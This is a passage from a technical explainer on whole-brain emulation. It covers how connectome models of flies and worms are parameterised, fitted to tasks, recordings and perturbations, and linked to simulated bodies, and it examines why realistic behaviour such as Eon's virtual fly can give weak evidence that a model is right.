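Some experiments suggest that memories are also stored inside cells. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating their input fibres directly. The neurons learned to pause their firing after a set delay, which is hard to explain by a change in synaptic strength alone. In 2018 David Glanzman's group injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, which then showed a stronger defensive reflex, much like the trained animals. The slug result is weaker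 evidence that cells store detailed memories, because a reflex can generally increase without information about a particular event.

Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, write that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that the question remains open. One possible compromise, proposed in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), is that molecules inside neurons store a model of the world, which guides changes at the synapses. If so, a simulation would need the state of those molecules even to recall old memories with its synaptic weights frozen.

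In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in connections and synaptic strengths. Only 46% agreed that a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, would in principle be enough to read out a specific memory, and 32% disagreed. Only about 7% of the conference attendees and 12% of the memory experts who received the survey responded, so these figures may not reflect views across the field.

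The respondents also estimated the chance that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memories from its preserved brain. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other animals of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive. Neither estimate covered whether the emulation could keep learning as the animal would have.

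## Estimating the values nobody has measured

Nobody has measured all the weights, time constants and thresholds of any brain, so every modeller has to estimate some of them. The simplest way is to give all neurons the same typical values. With more information, a modeller can adjust the values until the model performs a task, matches recordings of an undisturbed brain, or matches what happens when an experimenter activates or silences chosen neurons.

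### One set of values for every neuron

The 2024 fly model used the cheapest method. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire with the same equations for each:

$$\tau_m\frac{dV_i}{dt} = y_i - (V_i - E), \qquad \tau_s\frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the neuron's total synaptic input. When neuron $j$ fires, $y_i$ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

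$$w_{ij} = W_{\text{syn}}\, s_j\, A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the synapse count and $s_j$ is +1 for an excitatory sender and −1 for an inhibitory one. Shiu and colleagues treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and all other transmitters as excitatory. Earlier models and recordings of fly neurons supplied a resting voltage of −52 mV, a threshold of −45 mV, a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds and a synaptic one of 5 milliseconds.

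They tuned only $W_{\text{syn}}$, the strength of one synapse. They set it to 0.275 mV, which made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired at 100 Hz. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because the membrane charges slowly, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 mV at its peak. A resting neuron therefore fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 synapses almost together, or through fewer synapses in quick succession.

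The modellers tuned the model to make MN9 respond to sugar, so that response isn't a real prediction. The model did predict which neurons carry the signal, and the modellers compared this prediction with experiments on real flies.

| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which of ten known cell types respond to sugar (all do) | 10 of 10 |
| Which of those ten extend the proboscis when activated (all do) | 8 of 10 |
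| Which of five types needed for the sugar response weaken it by over 20% when silenced | 3 of 5 |
| Whether activating each of 106 cell types extends the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Whether silencing six chosen neurons weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Whether silencing five others leaves the response to water intact | 4 of 5 |

The largest test covered 106 cell types. The researchers bred flies in which light activated one cell type at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. Only 14 types produced movement, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 types it picked did produce movement, and 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that did. Over 164 tests of all kinds, 91% of the model's predictions were right, or 84% if the test of 106 cell types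 is excluded.

The model also made a new prediction about taste neurons called Ir94e. Biologists had thought that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

The grooming circuit was a separate test because $W_{\text{syn}}$ hadn't been tuned on it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Based on these counts, both groups should activate aBN1, but only JO-CE did so strongly, both in the simulation and in recordings from real flies. Running the network therefore predicted the response better than the synapse count of a single connection did. Silencing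 three inhibitory neurons in the model let JO-F activate aBN1 too, though nobody had tested that in a fly.

To test whether the wiring was responsible, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random while keeping their overall distribution. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real weights but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. A stricter control would also keep each neuron's total input and output, and retune $W_{\text{syn}}$ for each shuffled network.

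Moderate errors in synaptic strength did little harm. Accuracy was 88% with $W_{\text{syn}}$ 30% higher and 85% with it 30% lower, although the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Making inhibition 50% stronger or weaker left accuracy at 88 to 89%. Errors in sign mattered more. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

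The model's failures are more informative about long runs. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no effect in the model. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that inhibits the feeding pathway. In the model, the neuron Phantom inhibits is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Every neuron in the model stays silent unless something drives it, so a simulated fly without a stimulus would have no brain activity and could never start anything by itself. The model also wrongly predicted that another cell type, Usnea, was unimportant for feeding. Blocking neuropeptide processing in Usnea had the same effect on real flies as silencing it, so Usnea probably acts through a peptide that the model lacks.

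Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and prefer to compare broad differences between conditions. That is reasonable for finding neurons to study, but in an unsupervised run the absolute rates determine how hard the muscles pull and what the fly senses next.

### Fitting the model to a task

Instead of assigning the same values to every neuron, a modeller can let a computer search for values that make the network do its job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried this on 64 cell types that help a fly detect motion. Their model repeats the same wiring across 721 columns, each of which handles one point in the visual field, and has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Many of the real neurons don't spike, so they used smooth voltages:

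$$\tau_a\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + E_a + \sum_j \alpha_{ab}\, s_{ab}\, A_{ij}\, \max(V_j, 0)$$

Here $a$ is the receiving neuron's cell type and $b$ is the sender's. The synapse count $A_{ij}$ comes from the connectome, and the sign $s_{ab}$ comes from data on transmitters and receptors. The time constant $\tau_a$, the resting voltage $E_a$ and the strength of one synapse $\alpha_{ab}$ are unknown. Because neurons of the same type share values, there are only 734 unknowns, compared with over a million without the connectome.

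The task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves. Lappalainen and colleagues played film clips to the model's light-sensing cells, and a second, small network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the model's activity. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so it relied on the fly network to detect motion. The computer then calculated how a small change in each value would affect the error in the estimate, adjusted all the values to reduce that error, and repeated these steps. The researchers trained 50 versions this way without recordings from neurons.

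The better test of the estimated values is whether individual neurons respond like their counterparts in flies, because the researchers trained the network to detect motion and its ability to do so is not evidence that the values are right. They compared the ten best versions of the network with 26 published studies. Experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving edges. One clear error was Tm4, whose simulated response to a flash of light went in the wrong direction.

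With the full connectome but random values for the unknowns, the network still predicted light and dark preferences well, but not which cells detect direction. Trained networks that had only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, predicted activity poorly. Without synapse counts, trained networks could still predict which cells respond to direction, but not which direction they prefer. Predicting light and dark preferences required the signs of the connections, and the fly brain model was similarly sensitive to the sign of glutamate.

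T4c cells prefer upward motion in real flies, but among the 50 versions, some had T4c cells that preferred upward motion, some downward, and some neither. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so preferring the wrong direction raised the error by only 0.4%. This is probably because the decoder trained along with the network and could learn to read a downward cell as easily as an upward one. The rest of a real fly's brain has fixed wiring, so in a whole-brain simulation the same mistake could make the fly steer the wrong way. Recording from T4c would be enough to rule out the wrong versions, and would also determine the light and dark preferences of two of its input types, Mi4 and Mi9.

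Sparse wiring seems to make this method work, because each missing connection removes one unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover their activity from the wiring and the task. The typical correlation between real and recovered activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

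The method needs a precisely defined task. It suits vision well, but it is less clear what task a circuit for hunger or sleep performs, or how to score a whole fly that has to choose between many activities.

### Walking, grooming and navigation

Researchers have begun to use connectome models to study other behaviours. Shiu and colleagues describe how another group activated walking neurons and sugar-sensing neurons together in the 2024 model and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking. In 2025, The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reported that the neuroscientist John Tuthill had used an approach like that of Lappalainen and colleagues to identify a circuit that seems to control walking. Tuthill noted that most published models had made predictions about simple functions that recordings had already explained.

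The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes how Gizem Özdil and colleagues used a model of grooming to identify ten types of neurons that probably coordinate the movements. The model predicted that one inhibitory type would stop the behaviour. When the researchers tested this by activating those neurons in real flies, the flies stopped grooming almost immediately.

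For navigation, a model using the same neuron equation as Shiu and colleagues' reproduced the activity of the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. Minnick and colleagues' untrained network also found odour sources. These models mostly cover one behaviour at a time. If the values that work for walking differ from those that work for grooming, that would be a problem for a simulation that has to do both with the same neurons.

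### Why a good fit can be wrong

The competing T4c solutions are an example of poor identifiability. A parameter is unidentifiable if many values fit the available data equally well. A two-neuron circuit shows how this happens.

Suppose neuron A fires at the same rate as a stimulus $s$. Neuron B receives input from A with weight $w$ and may also receive the stimulus directly with weight $c$. Its gain $g$ is the amount it fires per unit of input:

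$$r_A = s, \qquad r_B = g\,(w\,r_A + c\,s)$$

The table compares three models when the stimulus is 10 Hz. The last column adds 5 units of current to B through an electrode.

| Model | $g$ | $w$ | $c$ | B undisturbed | B with A silenced | B with added current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 Hz | 0 Hz | 30 Hz |
| High weight | 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 Hz | 0 Hz | 25 Hz |
| Two routes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 Hz | 15 Hz | 25 Hz |

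All three models match a passive recording perfectly at every stimulus strength, because the recording fixes only the combination $g(w + c) = 2$. Silencing A isolates the direct route but can't distinguish high gain from high weight. Adding current to B measures B's gain, but only the two experiments together identify a single model.

A longer passive recording wouldn't help as long as A exactly follows the stimulus. If A also fluctuated independently of the stimulus, B would follow those fluctuations in proportion to $gw$, which is 2 in the high-gain and high-weight models and 0.5 in the two-route model. If the connectome shows that B has no synapses from the sensory cells, then $c$ is zero. That would rule out the two-route model without silencing A, but it would not separate gain from weight.

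### Fitting to recorded activity

The worm is the natural choice for fitting a model to recordings because researchers can record much of its brain at once. *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (Mi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of about 170 of the worm's 300 neurons, made while the animals sensed various chemicals. The 21 recordings lasted five minutes each, with four images per second.

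Their model gives each neuron a smooth voltage and allows connections only where the connectome has them:

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + E_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, f(V_j)\,(E_{ij} - V_i) + \sum_j G_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i) + o_i + \text{noise}$$

The curve $f$ converts a sender's voltage into transmitter release, $E_{ij}$ is the synapse's reversal potential, $G_{ij}$ is the strength of a gap junction, and $o_i$ is sensory input. The noise term allows for the large differences between recordings of worms given the same stimulus.

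The recordings measure calcium, which changes slowly, so they don't show the voltages directly. The model calculates 40 voltage steps for every image and converts them into a calcium signal. A separate artificial network estimates the voltages from the recorded calcium. The computer then adjusts the weights, time constants and resting voltages until the estimates agree with both the recordings and the equation.

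Mi and colleagues tested the model by withholding some neurons' recordings and predicting them. Versions with the worm's connections did significantly better than versions that could connect any neurons. Synapses whose current depended on the receiving cell's voltage also gave markedly better predictions than simpler ones, so the reversal potential seems worth including. However, the network that estimated the voltages received recorded activity from other neurons, which made the test easier than running the whole worm from its sensory input.

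Morrison and Young's model of 15 worm neurons relies on recordings even more. Morrison and Young estimated the weights separately from each of 22 recordings and then averaged them. This is risky because sets of weights that each work can average to a set that doesn't. While the model runs, it also receives the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. In a real worm, the 15 neurons send signals back to many of those 112, but the model leaves this feedback out. It can show how the 15 neurons switch between forward and backward movement, but it can't run unsupervised.

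### How many neurons someone has to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much of a brain a modeller has to record to predict the rest. They used pairs of simulated networks, in which a "teacher" stands in for the brain and a "student" has the same connections but lacks the teacher's single-neuron values, such as gains and baseline inputs. They fitted the student to the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks.

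A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The minimum depended on the activity's dimensionality, the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, rather than the network's size. In the fly's compass, for example, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons. If the bump keeps its shape, two numbers (the sine and cosine of its position) are enough to describe every neuron's activity, whether the ring has 50 neurons or 5,000. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied their method to networks based on the compass and on a movement circuit in the fly larva. Without the connectome, the student couldn't predict the unrecorded neurons. The theory also estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first.

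This is encouraging for large brains, but the test was easier than the real problem. The student had the teacher's exact connections, whereas a real connectome has missing synapses and gives only rough strengths. Dimensionality also depends on what the animal is doing. A fly that is only turning may need few patterns, while one that also feeds, fights and sleeps will need more. Before an unsupervised run, a modeller would have to record neural activity during every behaviour the run might include.

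### Two findings about the worm that seem to conflict

In 2023, Randi and colleagues found that the worm's wiring predicted the responses in their signal atlas poorly. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a later model from the same laboratory that predicted those responses well, but did much worse with a shuffled connectome. The results are compatible because the two studies tested different things.

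*A functional connectivity atlas of C. elegans measured by neural activation* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues) points out that simulations based on anatomy need assumptions about many parameters. The 2023 simulation's poor result could therefore mean that the wiring was misleading or that the assumed values were wrong.

The later model learned its weights from the recordings, and the connectome only determined which weights could differ from zero. In simplified form, the activity $x$ of all neurons changes from one moment to the next by

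$$x_{t+1} = W x_t + \text{stimulation} + \text{noise}$$

If someone keeps stimulating one neuron and the activity settles, the total effect on the others follows from

$$I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the stimulated neuron's direct response. $W$ contains the effects of direct connections, $W^2$ those of routes with two steps, and so on. This is how the model can explain a response between neurons that share no synapse.

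| Model | Source of the weights | Match with measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 simulation | Synapse counts, gene activity and assumptions | Worse than predicting the average response for every pair |
| 2023 simulation, refitted | Fitted, real connections only | Better, but still poor |
| Later model | Fitted, real connections only | 92% as good as the reproducibility of the responses |
| Later model, shuffled | Fitted, same number of connections in the wrong places | Much worse |
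| Later model, extra connections | Fitted, real connections and others | No better than with real connections only |

In the simulation with assumed values, anatomical numbers could not replace measured strengths. The shuffled comparison showed that the list of connections helps when a computer fits the strengths. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* adds that the later model also performed poorly without any connectome. With 300 neurons, there are about 90,000 possible one-way connections, and a model that can use all of them can easily fit the noise in one group of worms and then fail on another, even though it could have the same weights as the restricted model.

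The refitted 2023 simulation is harder to explain, because it also had fitted weights and real connections. The later work used a different model, fitted it to recordings of activity over time and scored it differently. The later model's 92% score is relative to how well responses repeat between animals. For example, if the responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, a score of 92% would mean a correlation of 0.46. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the improvement.

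The success of the later model also doesn't mean that signals outside synapses are unimportant. A model fitted without these signals can reproduce their effects by giving synaptic connections the wrong weights. Suppose a peptide carries a signal of strength 0.36 from neuron A to neuron C, and that A also connects to B and B to C. A model without peptides can produce the same response by giving each of the two synaptic connections a weight of 0.6. Silencing B would then remove the response in the model but not in the worm. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be very important for individual connections, and that differences between animals could hide some of it. Repeating the comparison in mutants that can't release peptides would help show whether the fitted synaptic weights include the effects of peptides, because a model with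 such weights should predict responses that the mutants lack.

### Fitting to perturbations

Perturbation experiments provide the information that the passive recording of neurons A and B lacked. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that passive recordings alone are often not enough to determine a model's parameters and that modellers need causal data from targeted perturbations. The worm model with the 92% score already used such data.

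Perturbations are especially useful when an unrecorded neuron affects both of the cells that a modeller is studying. Suppose a hidden neuron H drives both A and B, while A drives B with a true weight of 0.5. An experimenter can add activity $L$ to A with a laser at random times:

$$A = H + L, \qquad B = 0.5\,A + H$$

If $H$ and $L$ vary independently by the same amount, the estimated weight depends on the method.

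| Method | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| Compare B with A, no laser | 1.5 |
| Compare B with A while the laser switches on and off | 1.0 |
| Divide B's response to the laser by A's response to the laser | 0.5 |

Only the last method gives the correct weight, because the laser's timing is unrelated to H. The estimate is $\text{cov}(L,B)/\text{cov}(L,A)$, where cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together.

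*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using perturbations to estimate such causal weights across the fly brain, and using the connectome to predict where they are likely to exist. Given enough data, the method finds the correct weight between two neurons even when unobserved neurons affect both. The paper's simplified model of the wiring also suggests that much of the fly's neural activity takes place in small groups of neurons, and that these groups have little effect on each other. If perturbation experiments confirm this, researchers could estimate the weights one group at a time.

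The model that best fits undisturbed activity may not best predict the effects of perturbing neurons. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares artificial networks trained on recordings of mouse cortex without perturbations. Standard networks poorly predicted the effects of activating or silencing neurons with light, even when they had the best fit to new undisturbed trials. A network with realistic connections between cell types predicted these effects better, probably because the light targeted particular cell types.

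The behavioural effects of perturbing neurons can also constrain a model. The Transmitter describes how Benjamin Cowley and colleagues silenced particular neurons in male flies, recorded how the flies' courtship changed, and used the results to train an artificial network. Some of the network's predictions later agreed with the connectome. But Cowley warns that the more closely a model is made to follow the connectome, the harder it becomes to match the fly's behaviour or recorded activity. This could mean that the model lacks something important, such as gap junctions or peptides, and that a more flexible network can compensate for the omission with incorrect connections.

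Using the measured responses directly as the model's weights, without fitting, can count the same signal twice, because a measured response includes indirect routes. If A drives B and B drives C, each with a weight of 0.5, activating A changes C by 0.25. A model that added this as a direct connection from A to C would predict a change of 0.5. Fitting a network to all the responses together avoids this, provided that the network includes the right routes.

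Some perturbations also reveal little because other neurons can take over. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* cites an analysis of the worm in which only perturbations of certain highly connected neurons significantly affected function. Experimenters may then need to silence two neurons together to see what either one does, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

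The same paper argues that maps of neural signalling averaged over trials can't explain changes in behaviour over seconds to minutes, partly because a worm can learn during a single minute-long trial. The signal atlas combined many worms, so a model fitted to it could match the average worm without behaving like any individual. The right weights also depend on the worm's internal state. Andrew Leifer's team, which made the atlas, sees repeating the measurements in states like hunger as a future direction. Those measurements would show which values a modeller can keep fixed and which have to change during the run.

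## Connecting the simulated brain to a body

Fitted values determine how a simulated brain responds to a given input, but in an unsupervised run the input also depends on what the brain has just done. When a fly turns, the image on its eyes shifts, its leg joints bend and the smell at each antenna changes. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes two linked feedback loops, one between the nervous system and the body and another between the body and the environment. If a modeller plays a prepared list of stimuli to the model, both loops are cut, and the model's mistakes don't affect its later input.

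Minnick and colleagues tested how much their odour-seeking fly needed this feedback. When they replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2% of the odour sources instead of 95%.

### What the interface needs

A closed loop needs rules for turning stimuli into sensory firing and motor firing into force. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the connectomes of the female and male fly brain and nerve cord in simulated bodies and kept a register of every assumption, with about 150 entries.

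The simulation needs a maximum firing rate for the leg sensors, which respond to the angle, movement and load of each joint. Muñoz Arias guessed 200 Hz. With that maximum, the simulated leg resisted a push, as a real fly's leg does, but at 100 Hz it showed no reflex.

On the motor side, the simplest muscle model gives each muscle an activation $a$ between 0 and 1. Each motor neuron spike raises it by

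$$\Delta a = 0.4\,(1 - a)$$

and it then decays with a time constant of 12 milliseconds. With regular spikes at 50 Hz, the average activation is 22%. At 100 Hz it is 37%, and at 200 Hz it is 54%. Force therefore depends on the motor neuron's absolute firing rate, a known weak point of the 2024 brain model.

| Link | What someone has to measure | What Muñoz Arias used |
|---|---|---|
| Leg sensors | Firing at each joint angle, speed and load | Assumed curves with a guessed ceiling |
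| Smell | Receptor firing at each odour concentration | Published response profiles and a saturating curve |
| Vision | Response of each visual cell type to the scene | A separate visual model, with scenes recorded from a motionless fly |
| Muscles | Which muscle each motor neuron drives, and the force per spike | Published matches; some constants from other insects |
| Body mechanics | Mass, stiffness and damping | Existing body models |
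| Gut and hormones | Fullness, energy stores, and hormone release and removal | Left out |

Some of these values matter more than others. Muñoz Arias replaced the fly's muscles with springs, motors and more realistic muscle models, testing 20 settings for each connectome. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of the 40 cases, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second, even though a ready-made controller was coordinating the legs. A rough muscle model may therefore be enough to test a reflex but not to predict walking speed.

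### The Eon fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team, which included Philip Shiu, combined existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body.

| Part of the fly | What it is | Where it comes from |
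|---|---|---|
| Brain | The 2024 whole-brain model | Connectome, with the same values for every neuron |
| Vision | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues | Connectome, with values trained on a motion task |
| Taste and touch | Activation of known sensory neurons | Neurons identified by experiments; strengths chosen by hand |
| Commands to the body | A few descending neurons, which link brain and nerve cord, and the feeding neuron MN9 | Chosen by hand from published experiments |
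| Leg movements | Controllers that imitate real walking | Trained |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints | X-ray scan of a fly, in a physics simulator |

In the simulated fly, two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, sets forward speed. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's movement from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The method is reasonable for studying the brain, but the trained controllers replace the fly's nerve cord and generate the leg movements, so realistic leg movements are no evidence that the brain model is right.

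The visual model's output reaches the brain model, but Eon Systems calls it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects behaviour. The fly also can't escape from an approaching object, although the matching neurons in the brain model respond.

The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems says may be too slow for some behaviours. Suppose the fly corrects an error $e$, such as a tilt, at a speed of $k$ times the error it last sensed. If the command stays fixed for a time $T$ between exchanges, then

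$$e_{n+1} = (1 - kT)\,e_n$$

For slow steering with $k = 5$ per second, an exchange every 15 milliseconds is frequent enough, and the error shrinks by 7.5% each time. For a fast reflex with $k = 200$ per second, each exchange multiplies the error by −2, so the error changes direction and doubles in size. With an exchange every millisecond, the same reflex would shrink the error by 20% each time. A fly's wings beat about 200 times per second, so about three wingbeats would pass between Eon's exchanges.

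The Eon fly comes close to an unsupervised run, because the brain model's activity selects walking, grooming or feeding and the trained controllers only carry them out. However, when the fly stops to groom depends on how quickly the virtual dust builds up and how strongly the dust activates the touch neurons, and neither value comes from the connectome.

The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. But in its own technical account, the company says that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is more accurate,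 since nobody matched the simulation to a particular living fly.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how little a realistic walk can prove. They connected a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. The worm's 82 sensory neurons received random mixtures of signals from the fly's 148 body sensors. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.

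The worm's connections and neurons stayed fixed. Only the decoder learned, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for better performance, here for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the fly walked realistically, with normal joint movements and coordination between its legs.

This is possible because a decoder needs very little from the network behind it. Suppose two neurons oscillate at the stepping frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. A weighted sum of the two can have any timing, for example

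$$0.6\sin(\omega t) + 0.8\cos(\omega t) = \sin(\omega t + 53°)$$

A decoder can produce a separate rhythm for each of six legs by using a different pair of weights for each leg. The worm neurons didn't need to generate the rhythm, because they received it from the moving legs through the joint sensors.

The same training could hide serious errors in a model that uses a fly's connectome. If half the synapses had the wrong sign, the decoder might learn to interpret the altered activity. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might walk if it were connected to the fly body the way Eon did it.

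Brunton and colleagues also wrote that a random network would do as well as the worm's, but they didn't test this. One of the three reviewers for the journal eLife considered the challenge to the "uploading" claims well justified but criticised the lack of a test, and asked for tests with random and shuffled networks. Another called the result "a striking cautionary tale" but noted that worms crawl in waves, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit. The third suspected that behaviours without a rhythm, such as visual navigation, would be harder to fake. The video alone couldn't have shown that the model was meaningless, and the third reviewer asked how anyone could have discovered this without knowing it from the start.

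### A trained controller with the fly's wiring

The natural next test is whether a fly's wiring works better than other wiring after the same training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, did this with a controller called FlyGM, built from the FlyWire brain. Each neuron $v$ has a state $H[v]$ of 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At each step, the controller calculates

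$$M = W H, \qquad H_{\text{new}}[v] = f(M[v],\, \eta_v)$$

where $W$ contains the signed synapse counts and stays fixed. The function $f$, which all neurons share, and the values $\eta_v$ for each neuron are trained. So are an encoder, which passes 1,253 measurements from the body and eyes to the sensory neurons, and a decoder, which produces 59 commands for the body. FlyGM first learned to copy an existing controller that could already walk, then improved through reinforcement learning.

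The table gives the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees. The turns were at 3 centimetres per second.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, same number of connections per neuron | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
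| Random | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The fly's wiring clearly helped this controller learn. The rewired and random networks had equal connections, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. That comparison reduces the fly wiring's advantage over the rewired network on sharp turns from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

The result doesn't show that the controller works like a fly. The rewiring mixed up connections across the whole brain, so the advantage might come from broad features, such as short routes from sensory to output neurons, rather than from particular circuits. FlyWire also doesn't include the nerve cord, so the trained decoder had to replace the fly's leg circuits. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, the same change that stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the 2024 fly model, so a controller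 can evidently make a body walk well with excitatory and inhibitory signs that are wrong for other behaviours.

The game-playing flies of September 2026, which Mineault examined, are even weaker evidence. We can learn little about the connectome from a high score in a game if training can produce that score with almost any network.

### Hand-written rules can mislead too

Leaving out the trained decoder doesn't solve the whole problem. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, a hand-written rule slows the legs on the side with more odour, which turns the fly towards the source. It multiplies their movement by

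$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

where $e$ is the difference in odour between left and right. The valence $v$ is a single number that the program calculates from the output neurons of the mushroom body, and it represents how attractive the odour is.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt this simulation and separated the rule from the network. The table shows how many of 32 odour sources the fly reached on average.

| Version | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Key mushroom body neurons disabled |
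|---|---|---|---|
| Valence calculated from the network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Odour rule switched off | 1.9 | Not reported | Not reported |

A random walk also reached 1.9 sources. The valence was 1.50 with the real wiring but only 0.15 with the shuffled wiring. If $e$ is 0.5, the rule slows the legs to 40% of normal with the real wiring and 94% with the shuffled wiring, so the shuffled fly barely turns. With the valence fixed, the shuffled fly navigated as well as the real one.

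The rebuilt fly reached 71% of the sources, compared with 95% for the original, so it isn't an exact copy. The pattern is still clear enough to change the interpretation of the original result. The wiring determined whether the odour was attractive, and the hand-written rule steered the fly.

### What a brain without a nerve cord lacks

The trained controllers and hand-written rules do work that a real fly does largely outside its brain. Its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* simulates how signals spread through the wiring to estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other. Most groups of output neurons are influenced most strongly by sensors in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the throat have the strongest influence on the neurons that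 move it.

Weaker long-range connections link these local loops. About 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain to the nerve cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons run the other way. A descending neuron called DNp10 probably makes the fly extend its legs as it lands. An ascending neuron that receives input from leg sensors could inhibit DNp10 and stop the extension when the feet touch the ground. A model of the brain alone lacks that signal unless someone supplies it.

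These influence scores are estimates from anatomy, and the researchers stress that such estimates don't replace experiments. Rachel Wilson, who helped lead the work, compares the earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the nerve cord's wiring to find a circuit that generates rhythm. Three neurons were enough to produce the rhythm in the simulation. In a separate study, described in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, headless flies walked when researchers activated certain descending neurons with light. For some of these neurons, the fly needed feedback from its joints to coordinate all six legs. It also needed this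 feedback to slow down.

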